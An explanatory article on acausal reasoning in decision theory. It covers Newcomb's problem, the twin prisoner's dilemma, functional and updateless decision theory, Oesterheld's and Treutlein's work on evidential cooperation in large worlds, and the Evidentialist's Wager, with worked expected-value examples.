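# Acausal reasoning and expected value over distant or unobservable agents

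## Causal and evidential reasons for a choice

People usually judge a choice by its effects, as when someone takes an umbrella because it will keep the rain off. In acausal reasoning, they also consider what the choice is evidence for or logically tied to, even if the choice does not cause it. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims ought to choose. It matters to ethics because the universe may be large enough to hold many agents who think much as people on Earth do but are too far away to see or reach. Some philosophers argue that a choice made on Earth is evidence about what those agents choose, and that an altruist should care about this a great deal. Critics reply that nobody can justify the numbers needed to calculate how much it matters.

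### Expected value

The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the act. These probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief from 0 to 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea with a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. His mistake is clear in an invented example where passing is worth 100, the effort of studying is worth −10, and his chance of passing is 0.8 if he studies and 0.3 if he does not.

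- Study: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70
- Do not study: 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30

The student went wrong by treating the result as settled whatever he did. Decision theorists prevent this mistake by requiring that the states of the world in the calculation be independent of the acts, a rule stated in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. "Independent" can mean either that the act does not cause the state or that the act is no evidence about the state. The difference does not matter for the exam, because studying both causes a pass and is evidence of one. But one event can be evidence of another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, even though the first toss has no effect on the second.

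### Newcomb's problem

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, published the case in which the two readings lead to different choices, and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has already guessed her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed she would take that box alone. The contents will not change now.

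| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act on whose performance she would expect the best results. Its formula uses ordinary conditional probabilities, where S runs over the possible states and u is the value of an outcome:

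V(A) = sum over S of P(S given A) × u(A and S)

Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT takes one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act she expects to cause the best results. One standard formula, due to the philosopher David Lewis, sums over hypotheses K about how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does:

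U(A) = sum over K of P(K) × u(A and K)

The probabilities in the causal expected value calculation do not change with the act. The hypotheses here are that the opaque box is full and that it is empty, and p is the agent's credence that it is full.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so CDT recommends it. The two sides accept each other's arithmetic but disagree about which probabilities should guide a choice. One-boxers argue that they leave richer, and two-boxers reply that the set-up rewards irrationality. This familiar exchange has not settled the disagreement.

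With these sums, EDT favours taking one box if the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate, so the predictor can be far from perfect.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

A second case, the prisoner's dilemma, replaces the predictor with another chooser. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Hofstadter (1983) traces it to Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation in 1950 and credits the mathematician Albert Tucker with the name. Each of two players can cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

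Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, who sit in separate rooms and reason in the same way from the same considerations. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If they differ, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's table, with the twin's move replacing the prediction, and Lewis pointed out in 1979 that each player in such a dilemma faces a Newcomb problem. CDT recommends defecting because neither player's choice affects the other's. EDT recommends cooperating because, given that a player cooperates, her twin does too, and she gets $1,000,000, whereas if she defects she gets $1,000. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain that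 AI systems may often face cases of this kind because software is easier to copy than a human.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made an early argument for cooperating in a 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He describes writing to twenty friends and asking each for a single move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to count against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing and two defectors earned $1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Each player would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that if reason alone dictates an answer, it dictates the same answer to every rational player, so the only possible outcomes are all C and all D. A rational player therefore cooperates, because all C pays more. He called players who reason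 this way "superrational", with each relying on the others to be rational and to rely on everyone else in turn.

Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected and six cooperated. Defectors made $43 each and cooperators $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, gave the causal argument: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Most of the cooperators' reasons gave little support to superrationality either. One tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to record him as a defector. The result counts against assuming that clever people in the same position will all reach the same answer, though it leaves open what ideal reasoners would do. Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality; according to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the later work appeared, he conveyed the intuition through examples instead.

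### Choosing a procedure or a policy

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later attempt to still recommend cooperation without treating every correlation as a reason. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Her twin runs the same procedure, so she reasons that if it outputs "cooperate", both of them will cooperate. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has a working model of her procedure, so she takes one box. MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as a variant of CDT in which the agent picks a decision rule instead of an act and traces logical consequences as well as physical ones.

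Updateless decision theory, first set out in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), has the agent choose a policy, a full plan of what to do on each possible observation. She picks the policy that looks best by the beliefs she held before learning her situation, and then sticks to it. The standard test is "counterfactual mugging", in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $100. On tails it pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. If the coin lands heads, according to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, both CDT and EDT agents refuse, although either would have seen the value of agreeing if asked early enough. If the prediction is always right, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so the updateless agent pays. FDT in its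 usual form is also updateless; the main difference is that Dai's theory works out the consequences of a policy in a way closer to EDT's.

### What "acausal" claims

To say that an agent chooses for her twin does not imply that any signal passes between the rooms or that the twin learns anything from her move. Her choice does not change the past either. If she takes one box, it follows that the million was very probably there all along.

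In an example from Hofstadter, several people have each worked out 507 divided by 13 and put the answer in an envelope. One of them is about to seal her envelope with the answer 49 when she checks the division and corrects it to 39. She now expects the other envelopes to contain 39 as well, though her correction did not change what is in them.

A causal decision theorist who cooperates with her twin can agree that the twin has probably cooperated too, but she denies that this gave her a reason to cooperate. The word "acausal" therefore marks a claim about reasons, namely that some facts an act does not cause should still count in deciding whether to do it. On this view, distance and timing do not matter directly. Two agents' choices can be linked even if light could never travel between them, or if one of them chose a century ago, provided there are some grounds for thinking the choices are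 correlated.

### Where a link can come from

One possible ground is statistical evidence. Hofstadter imagines a county in New Hampshire and another in California that vote alike in election after election. Neither influences the other, but their voters are similar people under similar pressures, so the result in one helps predict the result in the other. Such a link can also come from a common cause that has nothing to do with reasoning. In the "smoking lesion" case, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, so smoking is evidence of poor health but doesn't cause it.

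Shared computation is a stricter link. Two working calculators asked for 6288 + 1048 will both show 7336. Calculators on Earth share much of their causal history, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the link would hold just as well between machines on different sides of the universe, built by species that had discovered arithmetic independently. Hofstadter's argument for superrationality needs a link of this kind. The behaviour of his friends looks more like the counties. The first seven replies he reports were five to two for defection. At that ratio, the final count would be about fourteen to six, which matches the actual result.

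A link can also exist because another agent has modelled the chooser, as Newcomb's predictor has. The model need not be a copy of the chooser and can be just notes on paper. A more accurate model makes the link stronger.

CDT gives these links no weight beyond what the act causes. Plain EDT counts all of them, so its critics say it must tell people in the lesion case not to smoke (refined versions avoid this). FDT counts shared computation and modelling but ignores mere statistics, so its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the lesion case. These distinctions are clear when the kind of link is stipulated, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a method for working it out from observation. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. It is therefore unclear how to classify the link between two people who half share a way of thinking, or between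 a person and an alien.

### Measuring the link

A correlated agent is one whose choice becomes more probable, by the chooser's own lights, given that the chooser makes the matching choice. The correlation strength, d, says by how much:

d = P(the other does X, given that I do X) − P(the other does X, given that I do not)

The value of d is 1 for an exact twin and 0 for a stranger whose choice has no bearing on one's own. For the 99 percent predictor, it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, counting a prediction of one box as the matching choice. Under EDT, the advantage of taking one box in Newcomb's problem is $1,000,000 × d − $1,000, which is positive whenever d is above 0.001, so even a very weak link can decide a choice when the stakes are large enough.

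EDT does not always recommend cooperation. Suppose one of Hofstadter's players has no idea how many people in her position cooperate. She might apply the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them, and treat every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. Her own choice is then a sample of one, so her credence that any given other player cooperates is 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. This makes d 1/3. Cooperating has an expected value of 19 × $3 × 2/3 = $38, and defecting has an expected value of 19 × ($5 × 1/3 + $1 × 2/3), or about $44, so EDT recommends defecting. If she had instead divided her credence equally between "everyone cooperates" and "everyone defects", d would be 1 and she would cooperate, so EDT's recommendation depends on which possibilities she treats as equally likely.

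In all these cases, the probabilities can be based on evidence. The predictor has a track record, the twins know that they reason alike, and Hofstadter could count the answers he received by telephone. An agent that can never be observed has no known track record and no answers to count, and it gives no sign of what it wants. EDT still requires a credence about what that agent does given each available act, and an altruist has to know whether the result would be good or bad. The remaining question is how this lack of evidence affects expected value.

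## How one choice can be evidence about many distant agents

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argued that an altruist should include distant agents in her calculations even if she can never observe them. Her own choice gives her a little evidence about what agents like her choose, and there may be so many of them that even a little evidence matters to her decision. He proposed that she help to promote their values, since doing so is evidence that they promote hers. Later writers call this proposal evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

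Oesterheld starts from a simplified version of Hofstadter's game. Each of twenty players chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Cooperating adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while defecting adds $5 to the player's own. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but a lone defector gets $43. As in the original game, players who think alike have an evidential reason to cooperate.

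He doubts that this reasoning has much force between people on Earth, who usually know a lot about each other. Suppose a postal worker with a nearly perfect record tells a player that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. She then learns almost nothing new from her own choice, so she loses her evidential reason to cooperate (unless she is updateless). People on Earth can also reward and punish each other over time, which gives them ordinary causal reasons to cooperate. Agents who are permanently out of each other's reach can't get this kind of information about each other, and they can't reward or punish each other.

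The argument runs as follows.

1. The universe is very large.
2. It holds agents who decide much as an altruist on Earth does, some of whom have different values.
3. Her choice is evidence about theirs.
4. She cares what happens where they live.
5. So she should act on a compromise between her values and theirs.

### Objections and replies

Nobody can observe what lies beyond the visible universe, so the claim about the universe's size depends on physical theory. Oesterheld cites the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 described a spatially infinite universe as the simplest and most popular model. A universe that repeatedly expands and collapses would also contain many correlated agents, as would one that constantly splits into branches, as in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. All of these theories might be false, but the argument is that an altruist's choice matters much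 more if there are many correlated agents, so even at a credence of 50 percent she should mostly plan for that case. Someone who cares about average welfare, however, has more influence in a small universe and could argue for planning for that case instead. The argument also fails if the universe is so large that everything possible happens somewhere whatever anyone does, because then no act seems better than another.

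The agents who decide as she does might also share her values, either because only her near-copies are correlated with her or because all rational agents converge on the same morality. She would then have little reason to compromise. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory is about how to pursue goals, not which goals to have. If the players in the donation game were sadists and the prizes were hours of torture, they would have the same reason to cooperate as players who wanted money. He adds that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both take acausal considerations seriously but have quite different values. This shows that such differences are possible, but two people from one planet are weak evidence about how common they are elsewhere. A later section discusses who is correlated with whom.

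As in the twin case, a causal decision theorist denies that the correlation is a reason to cooperate. Oesterheld assumes that some non-causal theory is right rather than trying to settle that dispute. He also notes that causal decision theory supports a weaker version of the argument under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, because an agent can commit herself now and so affect the many near-copies who will later branch off from her.

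Another worry is that some agents may be negatively correlated with the agent making the choice, so that her cooperation makes theirs less likely. Oesterheld replies that a group can contain only so much negative correlation. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always match. The general result uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. If each agent scores 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the variance of the total score cannot be negative, so the average covariance between pairs of n agents cannot be lower than −1/(4(n − 1)), while it can be as high as 1/4. With 1,001 agents, the covariances between an average agent and all the others add up to at least −0.25 and at most 250. One particular agent could still be an exception, and Oesterheld grants that the argument depends on how one distributes credence over the possible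 covariances. It also doesn't address agents who choose as she does but want the opposite.

Many people care little about distant events, or care more about their duties than about outcomes. Oesterheld accepts that someone who cares only about her own part of the universe has no reason to take part. He thinks such people are rarer than they seem, because most moral outlooks include some concern for how things go elsewhere. For example, people who refuse to kill usually also want fewer murders. But he concedes that behaviour is evidence against this, since most people who would rescue a child from a nearby pond give little to charities abroad. The distant agents must also care about what happens here, or nothing done on Earth could help them. He imagines a species, the Namuhs, that no one on Earth can help because they care only about other Namuhs and can exist only under different laws of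 physics.

Oesterheld argues that an agent who compromises should help others who cooperate for the same sort of reason, whether or not those particular agents can help her. The example is a long line of players who do not know their places in it. Each can add $5 to the payoff of players further down or take $2 for herself. Nobody can repay the player who helped her, so reciprocity cannot explain why anyone would give. But a player who gives has reason to think that the player before her gave as well, and so expects to do better than if she took the $2.

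Cooperation must also offer both agents something to gain. If a queen wants only paperclips, a king in another universe wants only staples, and each has 100 tons of steel, then every ton that one of them uses for the other's benefit is a ton lost to their own goal. Oesterheld thinks that cases like this are rare because most resources serve some goals better than others. In his main example, an agent who wants only to reduce suffering lives where little suffering remains. She can add 1 unit to her own goal or 100 units to the goals of agents who also value art, science or happiness. Elsewhere, an agent who loves art has run out of useful things to do for art but could relieve a great deal of suffering with few resources. If each helps the other, both achieve more of what they want.

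### A sum with a thousand agents

Suppose that cooperating costs an altruist's goals 10 units, and that each of 1,000 correlated agents would add 1 unit to those goals by cooperating. If her correlation strength with each of them is d, her cooperation changes the expected total by

1,000 × d × 1 − 10

which is positive only if d is greater than 0.01.

| d | Expected gain from the others | Cost | Net |
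|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

It makes no difference how many of the 1,000 would cooperate anyway, because she gets that benefit whatever she chooses.

A tiny d can be enough because she bears the cost once, while the benefits add up across agents. With only one other agent, cooperation is worthwhile if the benefit is greater than the cost divided by d. In Oesterheld's example, each of two agents is 80 percent likely to do whatever the other does, so d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must be more than 5/3 of the cost. With a billion agents and the same payoffs as in the table, d need only be above 0.00000001. Oesterheld suggests assuming that 99.99 percent of all agents are not correlated with her. If that still leaves a billion, and her cooperation raises the probability that each of them cooperates by one percentage point,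 she can expect ten million more cooperators. But nobody knows how to measure a d this small, and in the table's example, whether she should cooperate depends on whether d is 0.02 or 0.005.

The sum also assumes that the thousandth unit is worth as much to her as the first, and that what one agent contributes does not depend on what the others do. Oesterheld thinks this is natural when the agents cannot interact, and it holds for someone who wants as much total welfare as possible. It fails for someone who wants there to be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis somewhere in the universe, since a second proof would add nothing. The agents can have different values of d, because only the total matters, but there must be finitely many of them.

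When contributions depend on each other, even perfect correlation may not produce a good result. Oesterheld adapts another of Hofstadter's puzzles, in which twenty people may each send a telegram, and each sender wins a billion dollars if exactly five people send one. If all twenty reason identically and either all send or all don't, nobody wins. Their best shared strategy is for each to send with probability 1/4, which gives about a 20 percent chance that anyone wins.

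The expected gain does not depend on whether the 1,000 agents' choices are independent of each other, but the chance of getting it does. If d = 0.02 means that each agent is separately a little more likely to cooperate, she can be fairly confident of getting close to 20 extra units. It could instead reflect a 2 percent credence that all 1,000 do exactly as she does, and a 98 percent credence that her choice has no bearing on any of them. The expected gain is still 20 units, but she will most probably give up 10 units and get nothing back. Oesterheld says that his argument usually isn't a case of "Pascal's mugging", where a tiny chance of a vast reward outweighs everything else, because with many nearly independent choices the good result is likely. If d is small because she doubts that there is any correlation at all, this defence is much weaker.

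### The compromise utility function

The example takes for granted what "cooperating" is, but in practice an altruist has to decide how much weight to give other agents' values. Oesterheld first considers n perfectly correlated agents with unrelated goals. Each can produce b units for her own values, or c units for each of k agents picked at random from the group. If they all serve their own values, each gets b units. If they all help others, each agent has a k/n chance of being picked by any one of the n agents, so she expects n × (k/n) × c = kc units. Helping others is better whenever kc is greater than b, so in this idealised case an agent's own values get no priority.

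He generalises this by proposing that every cooperator maximise the same compromise utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it satisfies an agent's values, and the compromise is a weighted sum of the cooperators' functions:

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

The form of the sum follows from a theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, given the modest requirement that the compromise must rank one gamble at least as high as another if every cooperator likes it at least as much. If each agent's values are also additive in the sense above, the compromise splits into local parts, and each cooperator can maximise the part in her own region without knowing what the others are doing. The theorem does not determine the weights λ, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on her own values.

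Oesterheld argues against giving one's own values extra weight in a compromise. Suppose two agents in the same position each have to choose between 10 units for themselves and 11 for the other. If both give, both end up with 11. If both count their own values for 20 percent more, each treats its own 10 units as 12, which is more than 11, so both keep the 10 and end up one unit worse off. He is moderately confident that every biased compromise wastes gains in this way, but he has no formal proof.

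Neutral weights are hard to define. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 changes none of her choices, but it makes her values dominate the sum. One common remedy is to rescale every function so that the worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then do worse than with no compromise. A millionaire who had to count a beggar's wishes equally with her own would give up half of her resources and get little back. She would have no reason to join, and an agent who accepted the scheme because it favoured her would learn little about whether agents like the millionaire accept it. Oesterheld prefers weights that give every cooperator the same expected gain from the compromise. This leaves open what to measure the gain against, and whether a value system with more followers or more resources should get more. He mentions scaling all the functions to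 the same variance as a promising line of research. Under certain assumptions, this gives each agent the same voting power.

The weights may also depend on when the agents set them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, two agents will share control of a machine that makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. The first values a strawberry cake at 2 and a vanilla cake at 1, and the second has the opposite tastes. Suppose each can keep one cake or send the other agent 1.2 cakes, and the two flavours are equally likely. If they maximise the plain sum of their utilities, whoever prefers the flavour made gets all 2.2 cakes, worth 4.4 to that agent. Before they know the flavour, each therefore expects 2.2, compared with 1.5 if both keep their own cake. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, the first agent gets nothing from the plan and would rather change the weights. Oesterheld concludes that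 cooperators should use the weights they would have chosen before learning such news, as an updateless agent would.

### Treutlein's bargaining model

Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) shows that the cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions for the outcome to be Pareto optimal, which means that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Treutlein argues against setting the weights by rescaling utility functions, since that can leave some agents worse off than no compromise. Instead, he models the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem and considers the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome with the highest product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If one compromise gives two players gains of 4 and 4 and another gives them 7 and 2, the products are 16 and 14, so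 the Nash solution favours the first, although the second has the larger sum. The players never meet to bargain, but Treutlein suggests that a solution based on plausible principles could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people pick without communicating because it stands out.

The bargaining takes place under incomplete information. Each of n players has a type, which covers both her values and her circumstances, and she has credences about the types of the others. If values are additive and only types matter, the expected utility of a player of type t is

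what she produces for herself + (n − 1) × the sum over all types t′ of P(t′ given t) × what a player of type t′ produces for type t

When n is large, the second part is so much bigger that she can ignore what she produces for herself. A compromise then benefits her type if the expected gains from the other types exceed the expected losses from players of her own type, who give up some of their shared goals when they cooperate.

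The example with 1,000 agents left out those losses. Suppose 50 more correlated agents share the altruist's values, and each also gives up 10 units by cooperating. At d = 0.02, this lowers the expected value for her goals by another 50 × 0.02 × 10 = 10 units, which cancels the net gain. With 100 such agents, cooperation cannot produce a net gain at any value of d, because their losses grow with d as fast as the gains from the other 1,000. Even with many correlated agents, cooperation therefore produces a net gain only if enough of the correlation is with agents whose values differ from hers.

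Uncertainty about the other types can reduce the gains quickly. In one of Treutlein's toy cases there are two types with equal resources, and the value of spending on a goal grows with the square root of the amount. Let q be a player's credence that any other player is of the other type, and let x be the share of resources that each type spends on the other's goal. Per player, each type expects

(1 − q) × √(1 − x) + q × √x

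By symmetry, the Nash solution is the x that maximizes this, which is x = q²/(q² + (1 − q)²). Without a compromise, x is 0 and each type expects 1 − q.

| q | Share given to the other goal | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 5.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Halving a small q cuts the gain to about a quarter, because each player gives less and also thinks it less likely that anyone exists to give to her. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if value instead grows with the logarithm of spending. The case for ECL therefore depends on both how fast returns diminish and how likely the other agents are to exist.

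Standard game theory looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only her own. With additive values, every player in such an equilibrium serves only her own goals. Treutlein instead uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. The players' beliefs cover all their actions jointly, so one player's action can be evidence about another's. These beliefs are in equilibrium if each player's actions have the highest expected utility given that she performs them. In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation can be a dependency equilibrium, because each player expects that if she defects, the other will too. Treutlein proves that any outcome better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. The Nash bargaining solution is one example. So evidential reasoners can consistently cooperate,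 but so many outcomes qualify that the concept does not determine a single one, and the proof does not show that real agents have the right kind of beliefs.

Treutlein reports several difficulties. The Nash solution measures gains from the point where the players fail to agree, and it is unclear what that point is when no one negotiates. It might be the outcome where everyone serves her own goals, or one that players have chosen to strengthen their bargaining position, which can leave some of them worse off than a Nash equilibrium. A group of players may also do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves. With additive values, there is always a compromise that no group can do better by leaving, provided that a group that leaves must expect the outsiders to choose, from the strategies that are Pareto optimal for the outsiders, the one that is worst for the group.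 If the outsiders instead go back to serving their own goals, there may be no stable compromise that improves on the Nash equilibrium for everyone, since cooperation between two players can harm a third. The model also assumes that all players start from the same prior beliefs, which is a strong assumption for agents who evolved in different parts of a universe.

Both authors work with a finite number of agents. In an infinite universe, an altruist might be correlated with infinitely many agents. The total value would then be infinite whether or not she cooperates, so the difference between the two totals is undefined. This is awkward because a spatially infinite universe is one of the main reasons to believe that so many agents exist. Oesterheld expects that a solution to the problem of infinite value would preserve most of the conclusions from the finite case, but he does not argue for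 this at length.

### What proponents recommend

Oesterheld calls his central claim extraordinary, but describes many of his practical proposals as tentative ideas for further thought. He does not think anyone can currently use ECL to decide which side to take on abortion, mass surveillance or the death penalty. Most of the proposals would help a wide range of value systems at once. They include encouraging ordinary cooperation, moral reflection and a mixture of moral views, and putting more weight on concerns that many kinds of agents are likely to share. He also takes up the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that charities campaigning on opposite sides of an issue should redirect the part of their spending that cancels out to something both support.

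Treutlein explains that an altruist who campaigns for her own particular values gets evidence that agents with other values are campaigning for theirs. These efforts may neutralise each other, which counts against some kinds of moral advocacy.

Oesterheld particularly emphasises people's descendants, who will be smarter and better able to work out what distant agents want. He includes future AI systems among those who might act on the argument, and could imagine that getting them to reason well about decision theory is among the most effective things an altruist can do. He argues that these systems would still need good values, because the values each civilisation gives its AI help determine the compromise. Treutlein says only that ECL could have far-reaching implications for altruists' priorities, and he warns that promoting it could worsen other risks from advanced AI.

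## The argument that distant agents raise the stakes

Oesterheld's case for cooperating with distant agents assumes that causal decision theory (CDT) is wrong, although more philosophers accept it than evidential decision theory (EDT). In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption. They argue that an altruist who thinks CDT is probably right should still act as EDT recommends in most cases where the two theories disagree. She should have some credence in EDT, because well-informed philosophers still defend it, and she should hedge by considering how much is at stake under each theory as well as how likely each is to be right. If many distant agents choose much as she does, far more is at stake under EDT.

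### Moral Newcomb

Their main example replaces the money in Newcomb's problem with a cure for a fatal disease. Box A holds one dose, and each dose saves a life. Box B holds ten doses if the predictor expected the altruist to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected her to take both. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the expected numbers of lives saved under EDT are

- One box: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9
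- Both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1

EDT therefore favours taking only box B, by 8.8 lives. CDT favours taking both boxes, by 1 life, because box A adds one dose whatever box B already holds.

One way to hedge is to multiply each theory's margin by one's credence in it. If the altruist has 10 percent credence in EDT and 90 percent in CDT, this gives 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 in favour of taking one box and 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 in favour of taking both. She should therefore take both boxes, though the difference is small.

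So far the calculation leaves out everyone else's choices. Suppose that other agents elsewhere face the same problem, each with their own boxes and predictor. A Good Twin is a correlated agent with roughly the altruist's values, and an Evil Twin is one with roughly the opposite values. The net correlation is

K = (number of Good Twins − number of Evil Twins) × d

where d is the correlation strength. Assume for now that there are no Evil Twins. The altruist should then expect K more Good Twins to take one box if she does so herself than if she takes both. Under EDT, each of them can expect to save 8.8 more lives that way, so the margin for one box grows to 8.8 × (1 + K). Under CDT, the margin for both boxes is still 1, because her choice has no effect on theirs and whatever they do adds the same amount to both of her options. She should now take one box if

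0.1 × 8.8 × (1 + K) > 0.9

which is true when K is above about 0.023. Three Good Twins with d = 0.01 are enough to reverse the verdict. If her credence in EDT is lower, K has to be higher.

| Credence in EDT | K needed | Good Twins needed if d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 3 |
| 1% | 10.25 | 1,025 |
| 0.1% | 113 | about 11,250 |
| 0.01% | 1,135 | about 113,500 |

MacAskill and colleagues give the figure of 1,025 agents. Future people on Earth could be enough to reach it without counting other galaxies, since the paper cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10^16 future lives of normal length. If one in a million of those people were a Good Twin with d = 0.01, K would be 100 million. One-boxing would then be the better choice at a credence in EDT of little more than one in a billion.

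They call their numbers conservative, but accept that reasonable people will disagree about how many correlated agents there are and how strong the correlations are. The number of future people is also only an upper limit, because the argument depends on how many of them will face choices on which EDT and CDT disagree, and how much will be at stake in those choices.

The argument depends on altruism, because someone who plays the original Newcomb's problem for her own benefit has no reason to care whether a distant twin wins a million dollars. The argument doesn't require EDT, since someone who rejects EDT but has some credence in FDT can run the same calculation, though her K will be smaller if many of the links are merely statistical.

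### Whether to hedge between decision theories

If CDT is true, an altruist who takes only box B leaves a life unsaved, and her doubts about decision theory don't help the person who dies. MacAskill and colleagues argue against concluding from this that she should simply do whatever the true theory recommends, and they give several cases in which that advice seems wrong.

In "Almost Equal Amounts", box A holds $980,000 and box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing, again with a 99 percent accurate predictor. Both options have an expected value of $990,000 under EDT, but taking both boxes is better by $980,000 under CDT. Even someone with 90 percent credence in EDT therefore seems to have a good reason to take both. In "Empty Box", box A is certainly empty and box B holds $1,000,000 or nothing. CDT is indifferent, while EDT favours taking one box by $980,000, so even someone with 90 percent credence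 in CDT should apparently take just one. Neither theory alone requires both answers.

However, these two cases don't show that stakes matter. A person would give the same answers if she followed the theory she finds most likely and used the other only to break ties.

*Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* (MacAskill 2016) gives two cases that bear more directly on stakes. In "High-Stakes Predictor I", the opaque box holds a million doses of the cure or nothing, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. It seems foolish to risk a million lives for some gum, so most people would presumably take one box. In "High-Stakes Predictor II", the opaque box holds either a million doses and a stick of gum or nothing, and the transparent box holds another million doses. It seems foolish to leave a million doses behind for some gum, so one should take both boxes. Yet EDT is supposed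 to recommend taking one box in each case, and CDT recommends taking both boxes in each. Anyone who shares the two intuitions seems to be weighing the theories by what is at stake.

In the second case, EDT and CDT disagree only if the predictor is almost infallible. At 99 percent accuracy, EDT gives an expected 990,000 lives for taking one box and 1,010,000 for taking both, so it recommends both, as CDT does. Some of the intuition for taking both boxes may therefore come from doubts about the predictor rather than from uncertainty between decision theories.

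MacAskill and colleagues also report a study they ran with others, in which people were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem when the stakes were higher for EDT. This is evidence that people respond to stakes, but it does not show that they are hedging or that they ought to hedge. Nozick noticed the same pattern in 1993 and explained it differently. He thought both the causal and the evidential principle have some real force, and that the weights we give them should measure this force rather than our credence that each principle is true.

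The last case adds a book from the year 10,000 to Moral Newcomb. The book proves to anyone's satisfaction which decision theory is correct, and it costs $5 to read. Whichever theory is true, the altruist would do $5 better by acting on it at once than by paying to learn which it is, so if only the true theory mattered, she ought not to buy the book. But if she has 10 percent credence in EDT and there are no correlated agents, reading the book has a 10 percent chance of moving her from two boxes to one, a switch worth 8.8 lives according to EDT. If she hedges, the book is therefore worth about 0.88 lives, and refusing it to save $5 would seem reckless.

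The authors accept that only the High-Stakes Predictor cases directly support hedging. The other cases support the weaker claim that some sense of "ought" depends on one's uncertainty about decision theory. The authors also raise two problems they don't solve.

One problem is a regress. An altruist who is unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct needs a second-order theory of how to act under that uncertainty, but she should presumably be unsure which second-order theory is correct too. Under one candidate, My Favourite Theory, she would follow whichever first-order theory she finds most likely, whatever the stakes. She can't use hedging to choose between hedging and My Favourite Theory without assuming that hedging is correct, and a third-order theory would raise the same problem.

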